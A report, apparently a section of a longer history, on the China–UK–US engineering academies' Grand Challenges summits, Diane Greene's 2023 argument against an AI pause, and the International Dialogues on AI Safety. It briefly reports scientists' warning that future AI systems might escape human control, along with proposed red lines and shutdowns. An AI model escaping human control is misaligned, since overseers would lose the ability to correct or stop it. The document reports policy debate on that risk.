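Chinese and Western scientists have since discussed extreme risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four founders, is a foreign member of the CAE, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

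Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was the speaker most likely to raise catastrophic risk in 2019. He had co-founded the Cambridge centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Chatham House lecture*, 2019). In his keynote on the second day, he said this century was the first in which one species had the planet's future in its hands (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2019). He urged engineers to be "evangelists for new technology", but said many people feared it was advancing too fast for society to cope, and he expected "a bumpy ride through this century".

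The RAEng quoted Rees at length, but he does not mention AI in any of the quotations. The only catastrophe he names is a climate catastrophe, and most of his practical advice is about clean energy. The press office chose the extracts, so he may have discussed AI elsewhere in the speech.

Two weeks later, Rees gave a public lecture at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. In the abstract, he warned that technologies including biotechnology, cyber-technology and robotics were so powerful that even small groups could cause a global catastrophe, by design or by mistake (Rees, 2019, *Sir Martin Rees, UK Astronomer Royal*). A year later, he explicitly named AI as one of these technologies in the abstract of a Cambridge talk (Rees, 2020, *Existential Risk*). In both abstracts, he was concerned with what people might do with the technology rather than with AI escaping human control.

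Rees also wrote about the summit for The Engineer the following year, in *Astronomer Royal Prof Martin Rees on the role that engineers can play*. He called on scientists and engineers to warn of the downsides of their work, and mentioned extinction near the end of the article. His one forecast about AI was that it might revolutionise health care.

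## The pandemic, Beijing 2023 and what the series produced

On 18 December 2020, the three academies issued their *Joint Statement on COVID-19*, signed by their presidents: Li Xiaohong of the CAE, Jim McDonald of the RAEng and John Anderson of the NAE. The presidents identified three of the 14 Grand Challenges as relevant to the pandemic (better use of health information, better medicines and new tools for scientific discovery) and did not mention AI.

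The most concrete passage was about the genetic sequence of the virus, which scientists had worked out and posted online in early 2020. Bioengineers had designed the chemical steps, mechanical engineers had built systems to move tiny amounts of fluid accurately, and computer engineers had made it possible to extract the sequence from terabytes of data. The presidents recommended that "international collaboration, rather than competition" should drive the development of vaccines and diagnostic tests. They also called for countries to share public health information, but did not say whether any country had failed to do so. Washington and Beijing were already bitterly disputing how promptly China had shared what it knew, and leaving this out may have been necessary to get all three presidents to sign.

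The academies promised three online seminars in 2021, one organised by each academy, and a summit in China in 2022. The seminars took place on 19 April, 23 July and 20 October 2021. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, they covered engineers' response to the pandemic, the recovery, and how to build "a healthy and resilient future". The summit took place in September 2023, a year later than planned.

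### Beijing, 18–20 September 2023

The CAE hosted the fifth summit at Beijing University of Technology, and the other two academies took part online. Nearly 200,000 people watched the live stream, according to the CAE's *Sci-tech collaboration urged to address global challenges*, far more than any earlier summit could seat. But speakers who joined online could not get to know other participants in person, which was one of the main reasons for holding the summits.

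Each of the three sessions had six keynote speakers, two each from China, Britain and the United States. A CAE member chaired each session. One younger scholar from each country also took part, each in a different panel discussion.

The first two sessions were about infrastructure and carbon, and digital technology came up mainly as a means to other ends. For example, Ou Jinping of the Harbin Institute of Technology spoke about using it to help cities withstand disasters, according to Beijing University of Technology. The agenda also included some politics. Tim Lieuwen, an American energy specialist, planned to discuss geopolitics in his talk on how the United States could cut its emissions, according to Georgia Tech (2023), where he teaches.

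The summit did not discuss AI in depth until the last evening, in the session on the digital economy. Two of the British and American speakers focused on practical questions about AI or related technology. Alfred Spector, a visiting scholar at MIT, argued that engineers need to think about much more than data, statistics and machine learning for AI to work well in practice. Mark Enzer, of the University of Cambridge, recommended connecting "digital twins", computer models of real structures such as bridges and pipes, so that engineers could manage them as one system. Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, who had been on the panel about work in 2019, raised the largest question.

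### Greene's case against a pause

Greene began by saying that engineers have always used new technology to solve problems, according to Beijing University of Technology's *【GGCS 2023】Session 3* (2023). She thought AI would speed up that work enormously, because it combined "smarter-than-human intelligence" with usefulness in every field. Earlier breakthroughs had taken years to spread, but AI was advancing so fast that people urgently feared its downsides, including "humanity's potential eradication". Some experts had therefore called for a pause.

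Greene replied that it was too late to reverse the development of AI. She argued that engineers had coped with good and bad uses of every previous technology and "can and must" do so again, even though AI was gaining unfamiliar abilities. They should "double down on the good", in which she included reducing possible harms, rather than hold back progress.

This is the clearest discussion of catastrophic AI risk by an engineer at any of the summits. Shah had raised the subject in 2017, citing Elon Musk, but Greene took the fear seriously enough to argue about what to do. She was also responding directly to an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award,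 computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

They had a good reply to the point about the genie. They wanted to delay systems that nobody had yet built, and to use the time to agree on safety rules. They did not want to abolish existing AI, and said explicitly that they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. A laboratory can decide not to start its next training run, even though it cannot take back a method it has published.

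Greene's appeal to history is also weaker than it looks. She said that AI differed from earlier technologies because it was spreading much faster, but then relied on engineers' record with those slower technologies. In many of those cases, engineers fixed a problem only after it had done damage, as with DuPont's replacement of ozone-damaging chemicals, which Holliday had described in 2015. Fixing problems afterwards fails if people cannot recover from the first serious accident.

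The best argument for Greene's position is practical, though she does not seem to have made it. A pause helps only if nearly everyone observes it, and a company or country that secretly continued would gain an advantage over those that stopped. Safety researchers might also learn less during a pause, because they would have no stronger systems to study. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, so Greene was right about what would happen. A summit of American and Chinese engineers would have been a good place to ask whether developers in the two countries could have trusted each other to stop.

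Greene may have addressed some of this during the session. Hunan University of Technology and Business' *Academician Chen Xiaohong Chairs Digital Economy Session* (2023) describes her talk so similarly to the host university's account that both probably follow the same abstract. All six speakers then joined a panel discussion, which both universities praised warmly without reporting what anyone argued.

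### Self-driving cars and networks

The two Chinese speakers in the session talked about what AI and networks could do for the economy. Wu Hequan, a CAE member, described the move from 5G to 6G mobile networks, the use of low-orbit satellites to connect remote places, and the spread of "model as a service", in which a company rents access to a large AI model instead of building its own. He said better technology had made networks faster, more secure and more resilient.

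Zhang Yaqin (also written Ya-Qin Zhang), who headed Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, spoke about self-driving vehicles. He attributed their progress to better sensors, detailed maps, new learning algorithms and faster networks, and described five years of unprecedented investment and road tests by carmakers and internet companies. Neither university mentioned any risk in its summary of Wu's talk or Zhang's.

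Zhang's activities the following month show that there was concern about catastrophic risk on the Chinese side as well as the American.

### A different kind of meeting

From 18 to 20 October 2023, a month after the summit, Zhang helped convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. The other conveners were Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner. More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe attended, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute.

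Zhang and other participants signed a statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They warned that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. Another signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, was a foreign member of the NAE, so the signatories included people with ties to both the Chinese and the American academy. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of the academies.

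The signatories also made specific proposals, which partly answer Greene. They wanted governments to register AI models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. Governments should also define red lines that no system may cross, and any system that crossed one should be shut down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models should have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would stay within these lines. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These measures would give governments a way to stop a particular system, though they fall short of a general pause.

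The group has kept meeting, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In London, participants focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. They asked governments and developers to agree on a legal compact setting the level of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, according to Tsinghua University.

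The two series suit different purposes. The safety dialogues are small, last several days, deal with one subject and end with an agreed text. At the summits, each speaker briefly addressed a large public audience, on topics from steel to hydrogen. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the Venice dialogue to the Cold War conferences that grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Einstein and Russell asked scientists to meet "not as members of this or that nation". The 2023 summit, by contrast, had an equal number of speakers representing each country.

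One advantage of national representation is that a text on AI signed by the president of the CAE, a ministry-level body, would have given other governments a better idea of official Chinese thinking. Zhang and Yao are eminent, but their signatures don't commit any institution. Judging by the statement on Covid-19, a CAE text would probably also have been much blander.

### The joint statement of 2023

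The three presidents did sign another text, which they released at the end of the summit, on the same evening as Greene's talk. In it, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, they recalled the original purpose of the summits, reviewed the academies' work together and outlined future cooperation. They promised to promote openness in science, cooperate in more ways and work with other countries' academies. The RAEng described the text more briefly, as a statement about the success of the series and the academies' commitment to collaboration.

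Neither academy mentioned AI in its summary of the statement. The statement itself could contain a sentence about AI, but both academies would surely have announced a joint project on AI or an agreement on safety. The presidents must have settled the wording before Greene spoke, so her talk could hardly have influenced it.

### What followed from the summits

In a joint article published after Beijing 2015, the presidents at the time said that the summits had led to "international collaborations, friendships" and a fresh sense of what engineering does for people. Their examples and the joint work on Covid-19 show how much of this involved China.

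| Result | Year | Who took part | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research call on clean water | 2013 | US and UK research funders | None |
| Engineering Grand Challenges research call | 2014 | UK research council | None mentioned |
| Student business-plan contest in Beijing | 2015 | All three countries | 30 of 90 planned places |
| Global Challenges Research Fund | 2016 | UK government | None mentioned |
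| Robotics contests for schoolchildren | Announced 2015, to begin in 2017 | The three academies and FIRST Robotics | CAE was a partner |
| Statement and webinars on Covid-19 | 2020–21 | The three academies | CAE signed and was to organise one webinar |

The research money came from Britain and the United States. Funders from both countries announced the call on clean water within weeks of the first London summit, so a connection is plausible, although they must have begun planning it earlier. The largest item by far was the Global Challenges Research Fund, worth £1.5 billion over five years. The presidents credited it to the Grand Challenges agenda in general, and it is doubtful how much the summits themselves contributed to it.

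China took part mainly in activities for young people. FIRST, an organisation that runs robotics competitions for children aged 6 to 18, agreed with the three academies to base some of its contests on the Grand Challenges. This was the closest any of the programmes came to AI. The student contest grew from 90 planned places in 2015 to about 300 students in 2019. Scholarships named after the former NAE president Charles Vest also paid for graduate students from selected foreign universities to spend a year doing research in the United States. The presidents did not say whether any of those universities were Chinese.

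None of this produced a shared AI research project, a technical standard or a common set of safety tests, though the academies could fairly say they never set out to produce one. The presidents wrote that the best approach was to find talented engineers and "let them tell their stories", in the hope of attracting students to the profession and reminding engineers of their responsibilities. By that measure the summits did quite well. Zhang Jianyun and Deng Zhonghan also each appeared at two summits, and Wu Zhiqiang, who had spoken in Washington, chaired a session in 2023. People who meet several times over a decade may well come to trust each other, which makes it easier to raise difficult subjects.

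But trust is hard to measure, and the academies have not identified a case in which the summits helped Chinese and Western engineers solve a problem with AI. Cooperation was easier to see in energy. When the CAE and the RAEng held the annual meeting of a separate British–Chinese steering committee in April 2023, Li praised the committee's achievements in offshore wind power, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Steering Committee on Sino-British Engineering Technology Cooperation holds annual meeting* (2023). A committee that meets every year under the same two presidents can follow up its decisions more easily than a conference that changes host and subject every two years.

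### After 2023

No sixth summit seems to have taken place. If the academies had returned to their old timetable and order of hosts, the NAE would have held one in 2025. In June 2026 the RAEng still listed Beijing 2023 as the latest summit and gave no date for another, though it had not announced an end to the series.

The academies maintained bilateral contact. In the summer of 2024, the Chinese Academy of Engineering reported on a carbon capture symposium with Britain and on the eighth China-America Frontiers of Engineering Symposium, part of a series for younger engineers. The National Academy of Engineering scheduled another symposium in that series for April 2026 at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

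They also discussed AI, but at separate events. The National Academy of Engineering's *2025 NAE Annual Meeting* (2025) was on AI, and the NAE planned a webinar for that December on using generative AI to run electricity grids. In 2025 the CAE held a symposium with Singapore that covered AI. The CAE also co-hosted a world engineering congress in Shanghai that October, but its theme was "Engineering Shapes a Green Future", according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *Shanghai Declaration Released at WFEO 2025 GA & GEC* (2025).

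The RAEng attends a working group on AI at the International Council of Academies of Engineering and Technological Sciences (CAETS), an alliance of academies from 31 countries. The Chinese and American academies also belong to CAETS, so the three could still discuss AI there. In its November 2025 statement, CAETS (2025) called for international collaboration on new governance problems, and gave the oceans and space as examples.
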